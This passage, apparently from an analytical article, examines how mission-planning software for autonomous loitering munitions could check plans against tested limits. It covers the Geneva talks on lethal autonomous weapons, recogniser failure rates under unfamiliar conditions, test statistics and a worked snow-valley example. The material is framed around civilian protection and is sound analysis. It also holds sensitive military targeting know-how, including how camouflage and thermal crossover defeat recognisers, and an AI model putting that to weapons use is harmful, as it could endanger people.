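Suppose a foreign customer's munition hits a lorry in snow, and the manufacturer responds overnight by removing snow from every customer's envelope file. This would be a sensible safety measure, but it could block an American unit's missions without warning. To comply with the memorandum, the manufacturer would have to propose the change and wait for an official to approve it. Until then, the planning software would keep accepting plans that the manufacturer knows are dangerous. An advisory notice could inform planners of the accident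 during the wait while leaving the weapon usable.

The memorandum also requires the government's AI to be both reliable and robust. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions. Robustness means keeping up "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. The robustness requirement is a weak argument against hard refusals. Even if a recogniser is supposed to cope with unfamiliar conditions, nobody can show that it copes with snow except by testing it in snow or something very similar. After a successful test, snow belongs in the envelope file and the software need not refuse missions there.

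The White House thus lets the department decide whether the software refuses or warns, but it effectively rules out a refusal that only the manufacturer can lift.

### Limits in the Geneva text

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-party treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts under a Dutch chair worked on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group revised its draft many times and adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

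The limits most relevant to mission planning appear in an earlier version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It recommends that states ensure that those responsible for using a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake autonomously. The first three correspond to settings that planners of loitering munitions often make already. How to limit the number of engagements depends on the weapon. A loitering munition strikes once, so the limit depends on how many the crew launches, whereas a drone that carries several missiles needs an onboard counter.

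| Limit in the text | Setting in the plan | What software could check | What the limit leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of targets | Classes from the library | Every class is on an allowed list | Whether the recogniser can tell the class apart in these conditions |
| Duration | Length of search | The search is shorter than a maximum | Light and weather during the search |
| Geographical scope | Search area | The area is within set boundaries | Ground cover, and who is there |
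| Number of engagements | Munitions launched, or shots per drone | The total across the plan | Whether they all share the same fault |

The snow mission could satisfy all four limits, with one target class, a two-hour search, one valley and one munition. Meeting them would not show that the recogniser works in snow, because the text does not tie the limits to test results. The text separately recommends testing, including realistic simulations.

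A stricter provision prohibits using a weapon whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. This prohibition does not automatically apply when a test is missing, because a commander may still be able to limit the weapon's effects, for example in a valley without civilians.

The text also recommends measures against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Planning software can cause this bias as well as counter it. A planner may take a passing result as proof that the mission is safe, when the software has checked only that the plan is within the recorded limits.

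### How the limits changed in 2026

The July 2026 draft kept most of this. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the talks, lists the restrictions in paragraph 36 as covering scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. Under the same paragraph, only a human may change the weapon's target and mission parameters.

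That condition affects what software may do with a bad plan. A program that shortened the valley search to end before sunset without asking the planner would be changing a mission parameter, so it would be safer to propose the shorter search and let the planner accept it. A munition in flight that ends its search early because of darkness may also have changed its own mission. According to an automatic UN transcript, Türkiye told the group that it understands the text to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a human authorised beforehand. On that reading, the munition would be allowed to stop at a light limit that the planner loaded before launch.

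The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that the July draft was stricter about testing, calling for trials in "realistic and variable operational environments". The draft also required the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. More varied trials would provide more data for an envelope file.

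However, the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC wanted this restriction back, giving the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to civilian use by the time of the strike. A tank does not change its status in this way. Software could also have enforced the restriction easily by refusing any plan whose target classes include buses or lorries. It is probably the limit in the Geneva drafts best suited to a hard refusal.

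The text changed again in the final week. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another draft dated 3 September, one day before adoption. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate later complained that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were gone. The adopted limits may therefore be weaker than those in the July draft. At the same meeting, the chair said the agreed elements still specify how people exercise control and judgement over the weapons.

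The chair also recorded that the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon to depend on what the weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. This matters to planners because the American description is different. The group's description covers a weapon that chooses its own targets from a class, so a weapon that can hunt for any tank of a given model might count as autonomous even when staff send it after one formation.

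The December 2025 text only recommends its limits on targets, time and area, and it lets states apply them through software, orders or the design of the weapon. Planning software that refuses missions outside those limits would be one permitted method. The prohibition on attacks with unforeseeable effects is stronger, but it does not prescribe how to prevent such attacks.

### The dispute over binding rules

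In November 2026, the convention's Review Conference considered the report but did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty, according to the legal news service Jurist. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states opposed. On 21 November, states instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

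Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for binding rules at the conference, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. In September 2025, 42 countries had already called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Supporters argue that the drafters of the existing laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria also fears that each country will interpret the law in its own way. That could easily happen with plan checks, since two allies might fly the same munition with different software, one version that blocks the snow mission and another that only warns about it.

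The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia holds that existing humanitarian law fully applies to these weapons, that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. It adds that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war causes. Türkiye joined the September consensus but opposes using the text as a step towards a treaty. It also reads the word "must" in the report as referring to obligations states already have.

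China and the United Kingdom welcomed the report. Neither called for a binding treaty in their September statements. China wanted a mandate acceptable to all, and the United Kingdom wanted one that could win broad support.

The two camps agree that existing law applies but disagree about whether it is specific enough. Supporters of a treaty have a point about mission planning, because the duty to take precautions does not specify how long a search may last or how large an area it may cover. But a treaty based on the December 2025 wording would not specify those figures either. It would require states to set the limits themselves, so the specifier would still have to derive the numbers from tests of the particular weapon.

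## Turning test results into limits that software can check

Makers and armed forces have published no envelope file for the weapons described so far, so this example is invented. In it, the army has tested the munition for the valley mission in captive-carry flights over armoured vehicles and lorries. The test report lists the object, the conditions and the recogniser's label for every pass.

To turn this report into an envelope file, an analyst first replaces words with measurements. "Dusk", for example, becomes the period when the sun is between 0 and 6 degrees below the horizon. The analyst then groups the passes by combination of conditions and separately counts the armoured vehicles that the recogniser missed and the lorries that it labelled as armoured vehicles. For each combination, the analyst works out how high the true error rate could plausibly be and compares that with the highest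 rate the army accepts. Combinations within that limit go into the file, along with the recogniser version and camera model.

This works only if someone recorded the conditions of every pass. *Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions* (2025) presents a set of drone pictures labelled with the conditions an analyst would need, including altitude, camera angle, time of day, weather and illumination. Older collections are less useful. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) criticises DOTAv2, a well-known set of aerial pictures, for concentrating on certain places and times. If every snow picture comes from one airfield, nobody can tell whether the snow or the airfield causes the errors.

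The test pictures also have to be new to the recogniser. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent test set that testers withhold from the developers and that includes examples unlike the training data.

### What a planner can know before launch

A limit is useful before launch only if the planning software has a value to compare with it. For most variables, the planner has partial information about that value.

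| Variable | What the planner can know | What nobody can know |
|---|---|---|
| Target class and variant | The class, and sometimes the variant from reconnaissance | Turret position, open hatches, added equipment |
| Terrain | Ground type from maps, snow cover from recent pictures | The exact spot where each vehicle will stand |
| Light | Height of the sun, from place, date and time | Shadows on a particular vehicle |
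| Visibility | The forecast | Fog, rain or smoke at the moment of attack |
| Viewing angle | How steeply the sensor looks down, from the planned altitude | Which way the vehicle faces |
| Range | Limits set by altitude and sensor | The distance at which a vehicle comes into view |
| Camouflage | The enemy's habits | Whether this vehicle has a net over it |
| Similar civilian objects | Roads and usual traffic | Who drives through that day |

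The viewing angle changes as a munition approaches its target, even at a constant altitude. A munition flying 500 metres above the ground looks down at 30 degrees on a vehicle 870 metres ahead, measured along the ground, and at 60 degrees once the vehicle is 290 metres ahead. The file therefore has to cover every angle at which the recogniser may decide to attack.

The right-hand column is long because a vehicle's appearance varies so much. *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998), a study from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, explains that vehicles of the same type can look different on radar because crews turn the turret, open hatches, and attach fuel drums, toolboxes and towing cables. Five such yes-or-no details produce 32 versions of the same tank. Infrared images also vary with engine heat and the effects of earlier weather, which *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared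 vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga et al., 2026) notes cannot be inferred from an ordinary photograph.

Software cannot check a plan against details that nobody knows, so testers have to vary these details within each combination. Otherwise the file would list "tanks in snow" as approved when the tests covered only bare tanks seen side-on. Even with varied tests, an average can mislead. If a recogniser misses 1% of bare tanks and 40% of tanks under nets, and testers put nets on a fifth of the tanks, the average miss rate is 8.8%. But the enemy decides how many tanks get nets, and can raise the rate to 40% by covering them all. For details that the enemy controls, it is safer to base the limit on the worst test result than on the average.

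### How recognisers perform outside their training conditions

Public experiments rarely use the target-recognition software from actual weapons, but they show how much accuracy can change with the conditions. The longest record comes from MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles that the US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA released in the late 1990s. The images were made with synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a picture of the ground.

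MSTAR's users distinguish standard from extended operating conditions. Under the standard condition, the training images were taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and the test images at 15. The extended conditions include steeper angles, other versions of a vehicle and partly hidden vehicles. The 2020 survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* put the average accuracy of published methods at 98.15% at 30 degrees but 76.32% at 45.

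Modern networks reach about 99% accuracy under the standard condition, but not always by recognising the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every picture and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the right one of ten vehicles 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Researchers had warned about such background clues since 2004. All the vehicles apparently stood on the same field, according to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), so a high score there is weak evidence of how well a network would do on other ground.

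*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a larger dataset, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings. Its tests change one condition at a time. The results below are for ConvNeXt, one of the stronger networks in the comparison. Random guessing would score 2.5%.

| Change between training and test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96.0% |
| Different radar band | 88.4% |
| Different polarisation of the radar waves | 83.1% |
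| Downward angle from 15° to 30° | 63.2% |
| Downward angle from 15° to 45° | 45.1% |
| Downward angle from 15° to 60° | 21.3% |
| Vehicles facing directions absent from training | 21.1% |
| From open ground to city, factory and woodland | 16.5% |

The tests with changed conditions also had less training data, which accounts for some of the drop. Shaya therefore repeated the angle experiment with the same number of training pictures each time. Accuracy was 83–89% at the angle used in training. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Spreading the same number of pictures over more angles did not help.

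Shaya also trained a network on pictures of 30 vehicle types at two angles and the other ten at only one. At the angle they lacked, 45 degrees away, the network recognised the ten types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training pictures at that angle. It misidentified 89.5% of the pictures of the ten types as one of the other 30. An envelope file therefore needs separate limits for each target class, because good results for most of the library can hide a gap for the rest.

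Shaya suggests measuring the gap between the viewing angle and the nearest library entry for each class, and sending the picture to a human analyst if the gap is large. This doesn't require a better network. Planning software could apply the same rule before launch by calculating the viewing angles from the planned altitude.

Infrared recognisers have a similar problem. Eker and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a vehicle detector on three sets of drone pictures, mostly taken from 40 to 120 metres up. They scored it by average precision, which rewards finding vehicles, avoiding false detections and drawing tight boxes. The detector scored 63.3 out of 100 on new pictures from the same sets, 50.8 on a similar set and 25.6 on one taken from 5 to 20 metres. When the researchers added real infrared pictures from the two new sets to the training data, the scores on those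 sets rose to 67.5 and 52.3, so unfamiliarity had lowered them by about 17 and 27 points, separately from any difference in difficulty between the sets.

Training on a condition does not guarantee good results in it, either. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) of the German Aerospace Center tested detectors for small drones. Their reference detector missed 12% of drones in scenes with water behind them and 68% in urban scenes. It missed 64% in scenes with buildings, although these made up 43% of the training frames. The miss rate also rose from 38% to 65% when a drone was about as warm as its surroundings. This match, called thermal crossover, often happens near sunrise and sunset, so dusk matters for infrared cameras as well as daylight ones.

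The camera also affects how well a detector works. Lenhard and colleagues had pictures of the same flights from two infrared cameras. A detector trained on the higher-resolution pictures worked almost as well on the lower-resolution ones as a detector trained on them, scoring 0.61 against 0.63. A detector trained on the lower-resolution pictures scored 0.46 on the higher-resolution ones, against 0.69 for a detector trained on those.

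Drones against the sky differ from tanks in a valley, and telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling armour from lorries, so none of these percentages belongs in a weapon's envelope file. But they do make it hard to defend a limit that assumes snow or a steeper angle will make little difference.

### Three ways to draw the boundary

Suppose the munition did well in the desert at noon, in the desert at dusk and in snow at noon. Is snow at dusk inside the boundary?

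The simplest envelope file gives a separate range for each variable. If it allows desert and snow for terrain, and noon to dusk for light, the software accepts snow at dusk even if nobody has tested that combination. The number of untested combinations can grow quickly with the number of variables. Four variables with three levels each have 81 combinations, but three tests can cover every level: one with all the low values, one with all the middle values, and one with all the high values. Separate ranges based on those tests would allow all 81 combinations, 78 of them untested.

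Conditional limits can remove some of the excess. The file might allow snow only when the sun is more than 10 degrees above the horizon. However, somebody has to notice that snow and light interact before writing that condition.

A list of tested combinations avoids the problem, because snow at dusk is not on it. But the list produces more false refusals, and it still relies on ranges. If testers flew at 30 and 45 degrees, a plan at 37 degrees matches neither, so the file has to treat each test as covering a band of angles. The width of that band is a matter of judgement. Shaya's pictures are spaced 15 degrees apart, so they don't show how much accuracy drops over a gap of 7 degrees.

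The third method fits a statistical model to the test results and uses it to estimate the error rate in combinations that nobody has tried. Suppose the error rates were 1% in the desert at noon, 2% in the desert at dusk and 3% in snow at noon. A common model, logistic regression, works with odds, the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error. In its simplest form, each change of condition multiplies the odds by a fixed factor:

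odds in snow at dusk = (0.02/0.98) × (0.03/0.97) ÷ (0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.062

That corresponds to an error rate of 5.9%. The army would accept the mission if its maximum were 10% and reject it if the maximum were 5%. But the estimate depends on the assumption that snow and dusk do not worsen each other's effects, and the three tests contain no evidence on this. If snow at dusk makes a lorry's warm engine look like a tank's, the real rate could be far higher.

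On a page about AI testing, the Department of Defense's test office writes that testers can cover a large range of conditions only if they can describe the performance envelope well enough to interpolate between test points, and that machine learning has no underlying theory to support this. Dudgeon had a related worry about older recognisers. To keep the mathematics manageable, modellers often assumed that sources of information were independent, which did not always match reality closely enough.

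| Method | Snow at dusk | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range for each variable | Accepts | Good results at separate values carry over to every combination | Missed breaches |
| List of tested combinations | Rejects | Results hold throughout each band on the list | False refusals |
| Statistical model | Depends on the estimate | Performance changes in the way the model describes | Confident estimates where there are no data |

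A reasonable compromise is to count only the combinations on the list as validated, keep the ranges within each entry narrow, and use the model's estimate only to inform people. A mistake in the model then cannot cause an untested combination to be counted as validated.

### How many trials a limit needs

A combination belongs on the list only if there have been enough trials. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

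(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thus 300 trials without an error support a claim that the error rate is below about 1%, while 30 support only a claim that it is below about 10%. A single error in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. Brimstone's 21 hits from 22 shots in 2005 support only a claim that its miss rate is below about 20%, even if all the shots count as tests of one condition.

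The army would need 81 × 300 = 24,300 error-free trials to cover all 81 combinations of four variables. If those trials use armoured vehicles, they measure only how often the recogniser misses them. Measuring how often it attacks lorries would take another 24,300 trials with lorries. Eight variables at three levels each give 6,561 combinations, which would require almost two million trials for each kind of mistake.

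Even these totals are optimistic. If the true error rate were exactly 1% in every combination, about four of the 81 would still, by luck, show no errors in 300 trials. To keep the chance of even one such result to 5%, testers would need about 735 trials per combination, or nearly 60,000 in all.

The rule can also be too strict. A recogniser with a true error rate of 0.5%, half of what the army allows, has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 300 trials. The army would then leave a good combination out of the file, causing false refusals. Allowing one error reduces this risk, but the army would then need 473 trials to support the same 1% limit.

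The trials also have to be independent, and video frames seldom are. Suppose an aircraft makes ten passes over a tank and records 30 frames on each. If the frames from each pass all succeed or fail together, the test contains ten trials rather than 300, and ten trials without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below about 26%. Shaya treats pictures of a vehicle from neighbouring directions as near-duplicates, and Eker and colleagues kept only every tenth frame of one collection because consecutive frames were so similar.

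Collecting varied pictures is slow. For *ATRNet-STAR*, eight people gathered data for six months, then 14 labellers and two inspectors worked for about four more. This produced roughly 97,000 pictures. But the flights took place mostly at night and avoided rain and snow, so the pictures could not support a limit for bad weather.

### How testers manage with fewer trials

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Testers therefore take shortcuts, and each shortcut adds an assumption that the envelope file should record.

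Software testers can avoid trying every combination by choosing a small set in which every pair of values occurs at least once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes this kind of set, a covering array, as the most common type of test suite in its field. *FairSense* (2025) explains that ten two-level variables have 1,024 combinations, but 12 tests cover every pair of values. For four three-level variables, nine tests are enough.

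| Test | Terrain | Light | Visibility | Downward angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desert | Day | Clear | 15° |
| 2 | Desert | Dusk | Haze | 30° |
| 3 | Desert | Night | Rain or snowfall | 45° |
| 4 | Grass | Day | Haze | 45° |
| 5 | Grass | Dusk | Rain or snowfall | 15° |
| 6 | Grass | Night | Clear | 30° |
| 7 | Snow | Day | Rain or snowfall | 30° |
| 8 | Snow | Dusk | Clear | 45° |
| 9 | Snow | Night | Haze | 15° |

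At 300 trials per row, the programme shrinks from 24,300 trials to 2,700. The smaller programme is adequate only if no failure needs three or more conditions at once. For a mission in snow, at dusk, in haze and at 15 degrees, every pair of conditions would have been tested, but no test would have combined snow, dusk and haze. The method also works better for ordinary software, where the same input usually triggers a bug every time and one test per row may be enough. A recogniser may fail on one tank in fifty, so each row still needs hundreds of trials.

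Testers can also pool their trials. If they spread 300 trials evenly over the nine rows and see no errors, the average error rate across that mix is below about 1%. But each row has only about 33 trials, which support a rate below about 9% for that row. The pooled figure holds for a mission only if its conditions resemble the mix, and a single mission usually falls within one or two rows.

Some programmes test the hardest conditions and assume that the system will perform at least as well in easier ones. That assumption fails if people misjudge which conditions are hard for a network. The detector that Lenhard and colleagues tested missed 69% of medium-sized drones but only 34% of small ones, although one would expect larger objects to be easier to spot. This was probably because few medium-sized drones appeared in its training data.

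Dropping variables with little effect saves more, since removing one three-level variable cuts the number of combinations by two thirds. In the *ATRNet-STAR* results, changing the radar band reduced accuracy far less than changing the surroundings did, so a tester with a similar radar might spend most trials on surroundings and angle. But a variable that has little effect in easy conditions may matter in difficult ones.

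Simulation is cheap and can produce snow on demand, but a simulated test is valid only if the simulated pictures resemble real ones in whatever features the recogniser uses. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that recognisers trained on simulated radar pictures do not generalise well to real measurements. This finding concerns training, but pictures too unrealistic to learn from are probably also poor for testing. Simulation is more useful for finding weak spots, which testers can then check in real flights, than for adding combinations to the file.

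### ISO 34503 as a model for the file

Makers of automated road vehicles also have to describe the conditions in which their driving systems are designed to function, called the operational design domain. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), or ISO 34503, gives them a format for doing so. It sorts conditions into fixed scenery, the environment and moving objects, and divides each group further. The descriptions must be readable by people and have measurable boundaries. "Light rain", for example, means less than 2.5 mm an hour.

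The format also lets users include, exclude or link conditions. In one example in the standard, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. An envelope file could use the same kind of statement to lower the permitted search altitude in haze.

Two of the standard's rules would be dangerous in a weapon. If a maker names a broad condition such as rainfall, the standard includes every kind of rainfall, and if a maker names a zone, it includes everything inside that the maker does not exclude. An envelope file should instead treat anything it does not mention as untested.

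The standard also leaves basic test procedures to others, and it describes what a system is designed for, whereas an envelope file has to show what tests support. Each entry therefore needs its evidence attached. An invented entry for the munition might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target class | Armoured vehicles, three variants |
| Terrain | Open ground with full snow cover |
| Light | Sun at least 10° above the horizon |
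| Visibility | At least 5 km, no falling snow |
| Downward angle | 25° to 35° |
| Range | Up to 1,200 m |
| Varied during trials | Direction, turret position, fuel drums, nets |
| Armoured vehicles missed | 0 of 300 (upper bound 1%) |
| Lorries labelled as armoured vehicles | 0 of 300 (upper bound 1%) |
| Valid for | One recogniser version and one camera model |

ISO also recommends testing inside, across and outside the boundary. For the munition, a few dozen passes in snow just after sunset would be too few to justify adding dusk to the file, but they could show whether the recogniser gets slightly worse in those conditions or starts mistaking lorries for targets.

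## Checking a mission plan against the limits

A plan check compares each small part of the search area, at each stage of the search, with the limits in the envelope file. Checking only averages can miss a plan that takes the munition over a village or keeps it searching after dark.

The example in this section and all its figures are invented. The munition's envelope file contains the sample entry for open, snow-covered ground, with the sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon and visibility of at least 5 km. In March, a planner selects armoured vehicles as the target and draws a search area of 24 km² in a snowy valley. A village and a margin around it for navigation errors cover 3 km² of this area, and nobody has tested the recogniser over villages. The search is planned for 16:30 to 18:30.

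### From the plan to the cells

The software reads the target classes, search area, times and altitude from the plan. It also confirms that the envelope file matches the recogniser version and camera on this munition, since otherwise its entries don't apply. "Armoured vehicles" might cover five variants in the target-class library when testers have tried only three. In this plan, the planner has picked those three. The software checks the plan against the limits for each class separately, because the munition may attack any of them.

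It then divides the area into squares of 1 km² and the two hours into steps of five minutes. One square during one step is a cell, so the plan's 24 squares and 24 steps make 576 cells. The software takes each cell's terrain from maps and recent pictures, and its visibility from the weather forecast. The munition flies 500 metres above the ground, so at the entry's downward angles of 25 to 35 degrees its targets are about 870 to 1,180 metres away, within the 1,200-metre range limit.

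The height of the sun needs no forecast. It depends on the latitude φ, the sun's declination δ (its angle north or south of the equator, which changes with the date) and the hour angle *H*, which grows by 15 degrees for every hour after solar noon:

sin(height) = sin φ × sin δ + cos φ × cos δ × cos H

The valley lies at 45 degrees north, the date is the equinox (so δ is zero), and solar noon is at 12:02. The sun is therefore 16 degrees high at 16:30, drops below the tested minimum of 10 degrees at 17:05, and is 5 degrees below the horizon at 18:30. Only the first 35 of the 120 minutes meet the light limit.

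Hills can complicate this. If a ridge to the west rises 12 degrees above the horizon, the ground behind it loses direct sunlight at 16:54. The software can calculate this from a height map, but the envelope file would have to record whether the tests included vehicles in shadow. This valley is wide enough that shadows from the hills are not a problem.

Smaller cells waste less usable area and time, because the software has to judge each cell by its worst part. A square that is half village counts as village, and a time step that ends in poor light counts as poor light. With 15-minute steps, the step from 17:00 to 17:15 would fail, and the planner would lose five usable minutes. Squares of 100 metres would produce 57,600 cells, which a computer could still check easily, but maps and forecasts are often too coarse to justify squares that small.

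### Inside, outside or unknown

For each cell, the software looks for a single entry in the envelope file that fits all the cell's values. Separate tests in snow and at dusk are therefore not enough to pass a cell that combines the two. The cell is inside if an entry fits, outside if the known values rule out every entry, and unknown if the answer depends on a missing or uncertain value.

A cell can fall outside the validated limits either because the recogniser failed its tests in those conditions or because nobody tested it in them. The software should show the planner which reason applies, because the case for flying over a village is much stronger if the recogniser is untested in those conditions than if it mistook buses for tanks when tested.

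Some missing values don't affect the result. After 17:05 the light rules out every cell, so visibility no longer matters. If an old satellite picture leaves it unclear whether a square has snow or grass, and the file allows both in that light, the square is within the limits either way. If a missing value could change the result, somebody has to find it, perhaps by sending a reconnaissance drone.

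A program that only compares terrain with a list of forbidden types will pass a cell whose terrain field is empty, because an empty field matches nothing on the list. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) describe a related difficulty in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*. They check robots' missions with OWL, a language for facts and rules that allows for facts missing from its records. If a rule requires every search area to have a terrain type and the planner has entered none, an OWL program can infer that some type exists and report no error. The researchers were therefore considering SHACL, a language designed for checking data. A plan check needs to keep reporting a missing value until someone supplies it.

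### Forecasts

The forecast gives a 30% chance that visibility in the valley will be below 5 km. For simplicity, this example assumes that fog either covers the whole valley throughout the search or does not appear at all.

Armed forces already have software that compares weather forecasts with the limits of their equipment. The U.S. Army's *MyWIDA helps solve complexities of battlespace weather* describes a tool that marks the expected effect green if it degrades a system by less than 25%, amber from 25% to 75%, and red above that. ArcGIS's *Introduction to Weather Operational Effects* describes a commercial product that applies thresholds from military doctrine to forecasts and displays the results as charts and map overlays. These tools show that the forecast part of a plan check is practical, but their thresholds would need replacing, because a recogniser that finds 20% fewer tanks and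 one that attacks 20% more lorries might both count as green, although the second is far more dangerous.

If the plan check used only the most likely weather, visibility would pass and the planner would never learn of the 30% risk. Requiring certainty would make the software mark almost every plan as unknown, because hardly any forecast is certain. A commander could set a maximum, such as a 10% chance of breaching a limit, but somebody would have to justify the number.

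For visibility, a conditional result is more useful. The cell is within the limits if visibility is at least 5 km, and the crew must confirm this before launch. The measurement has to come from the valley, since a launch site 90 km away may be clear when the valley is not. It will still be half an hour old when the munition arrives, so some of the forecast risk remains.

The software also must not treat the weather in each square as independent. Fog covers either the whole valley or none of it, so a 30% chance of fog leaves a 70% chance that all 21 squares of open ground are clear. If the software treated the squares as independent, it would calculate that chance as 0.7^21, or about 0.06%.

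### Combining the cells

The 576 cells give the following results.

| Ground | 16:30 to 17:05 | 17:05 to 18:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Open snow, 21 km² | 147 cells unknown, because of visibility | 357 cells outside, because of light |
| Village, 3 km² | 21 cells outside, because of terrain | 51 cells outside, because of terrain and light |

One way to combine them is to require a minimum share of cells to be inside the limits. This plan would fail almost any such test, because only 147 cells, or 26%, are inside the limits even in clear weather. But a 90% requirement would let a planner include more than 2 km² of village in a plan that was otherwise inside the limits, and the munition could attack there as easily as anywhere else.

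Letting the worst cell decide the plan's status is safer. The plan is outside the limits if any cell is outside, unknown if none is outside but at least one is unknown, and inside only if every cell is inside. The software should still report the numbers and the reasons, because otherwise the planner learns only that something is wrong. Here the map would show the village in one colour, and a timeline would show the light failing at 17:05.

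### A plan that would pass

To repair the plan, the software first removes the three village squares, because they fail at every time of day. It then looks for the longest unbroken period in which all the remaining squares meet the limits, leaving the visibility condition for the crew to confirm. The repaired plan covers 21 km² from 16:30 to 17:05.

The munition also has to search that area in the time available. If it flies at 180 km/h and its camera covers a strip 300 metres wide, it searches 54 km² an hour, so one sweep of 21 km² takes about 23 minutes. That leaves almost 12 minutes for turns.

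| Setting | Original plan | Repaired plan |
|---|---|---|
| Search area | 24 km² | 21 km², without the village |
| Search time | 16:30 to 18:30 | 16:30 to 17:05 |
| Full sweeps, ignoring turns | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Visibility | Forecast only | At least 5 km, confirmed before launch |
| Result | Outside | Inside, if the crew confirms visibility |

If the armoured vehicles are equally likely to arrive at any moment in the two hours, the repaired plan's shorter search covers only 29% of the possible arrival times. The vehicles could also shelter in the village, which is now off limits to the munition. The software could offer a second repair, a search from 15:05 to 17:05, which keeps the full two hours. Whether that helps depends on when the vehicles will arrive, which is not in the plan data, so the software should present both options and let the planner choose. Whether it should also block the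 original plan is a separate decision.

Any delay requires a new check. If the launch slips by 20 minutes, only 15 minutes of usable light remain, too few for a full sweep.

### The risk that remains

A plan inside the limits can still lead to a wrong attack. Suppose the recogniser picks out an average of 0.002 false targets per km² inside the limits and 0.02 outside them. If the munition searches an area *A* at a rate *r*, the chance of at least one false target is:

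P = 1 − e^(−r × A)

For 24 km², the formula gives 4.7% inside the limits and 38% outside. It assumes a Poisson process, in which false targets occur independently and at a constant average rate. It also counts each square kilometre once and assumes that the munition does not find a real target first.

If these assumptions are wrong, the estimated chance of meeting a false target could be too high or too low. Lorries often travel together, and a recogniser that mistakes one for a target may mistake the whole convoy. If false targets outside the limits came in groups of five, with the same average number per km², the chance of meeting any would fall from 38% to 9%. But the original plan allows 4.5 sweeps, or 108 km² of searching, and if new lorries kept arriving between sweeps, the chance outside the limits would rise to 88%.

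The rates also depend on traffic. One lorry per 5 km² and a 1% chance of mistaking each for an armoured vehicle would give the rate of 0.002 per km² inside the limits. On a busy day with ten times as many lorries, the rate would be 0.02, as bad as the assumed rate outside the limits, even though the recogniser would be working as well as it did in its tests. A planner therefore needs to know how much traffic to expect as well as the result of the plan check.

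The repaired plan covers 21 km², so its risk is 4.1% in good visibility and 34.3% in poor visibility. If the crew launches whatever the weather, the overall risk is 0.7 × 4.1% + 0.3 × 34.3%, or about 13%, mostly from launches in poor visibility. If the crew checks the valley first and cancels four out of five missions when visibility is poor, 70 of every 100 planned missions launch in good visibility and six in poor. The risk per launch then falls to 6.5%.

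The rate outside the limits is the least reliable number here because it has not been measured. It could be close to the rate inside the limits or many times higher. Planning software that displayed "38%" would make a guess look like a test result. It would be better to show the rate inside the limits, with its upper bound from the tests, and state that the rate outside is unknown.

### Mission orders that testers can check completely

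The plan also specifies what the munition should do next in each situation, such as when it finds nothing. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have worked for decades on a way to check such instructions before launch, mainly for unmanned submarines.

In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) write a mission as a flow chart of goals. Their example has five goals: search area A, take a sample there, search area B, meet another vehicle, and return to base. Each goal ends in success or failure, and the chart specifies what follows in either case. If the search of area A fails, the vehicle skips the sample and goes to area B.

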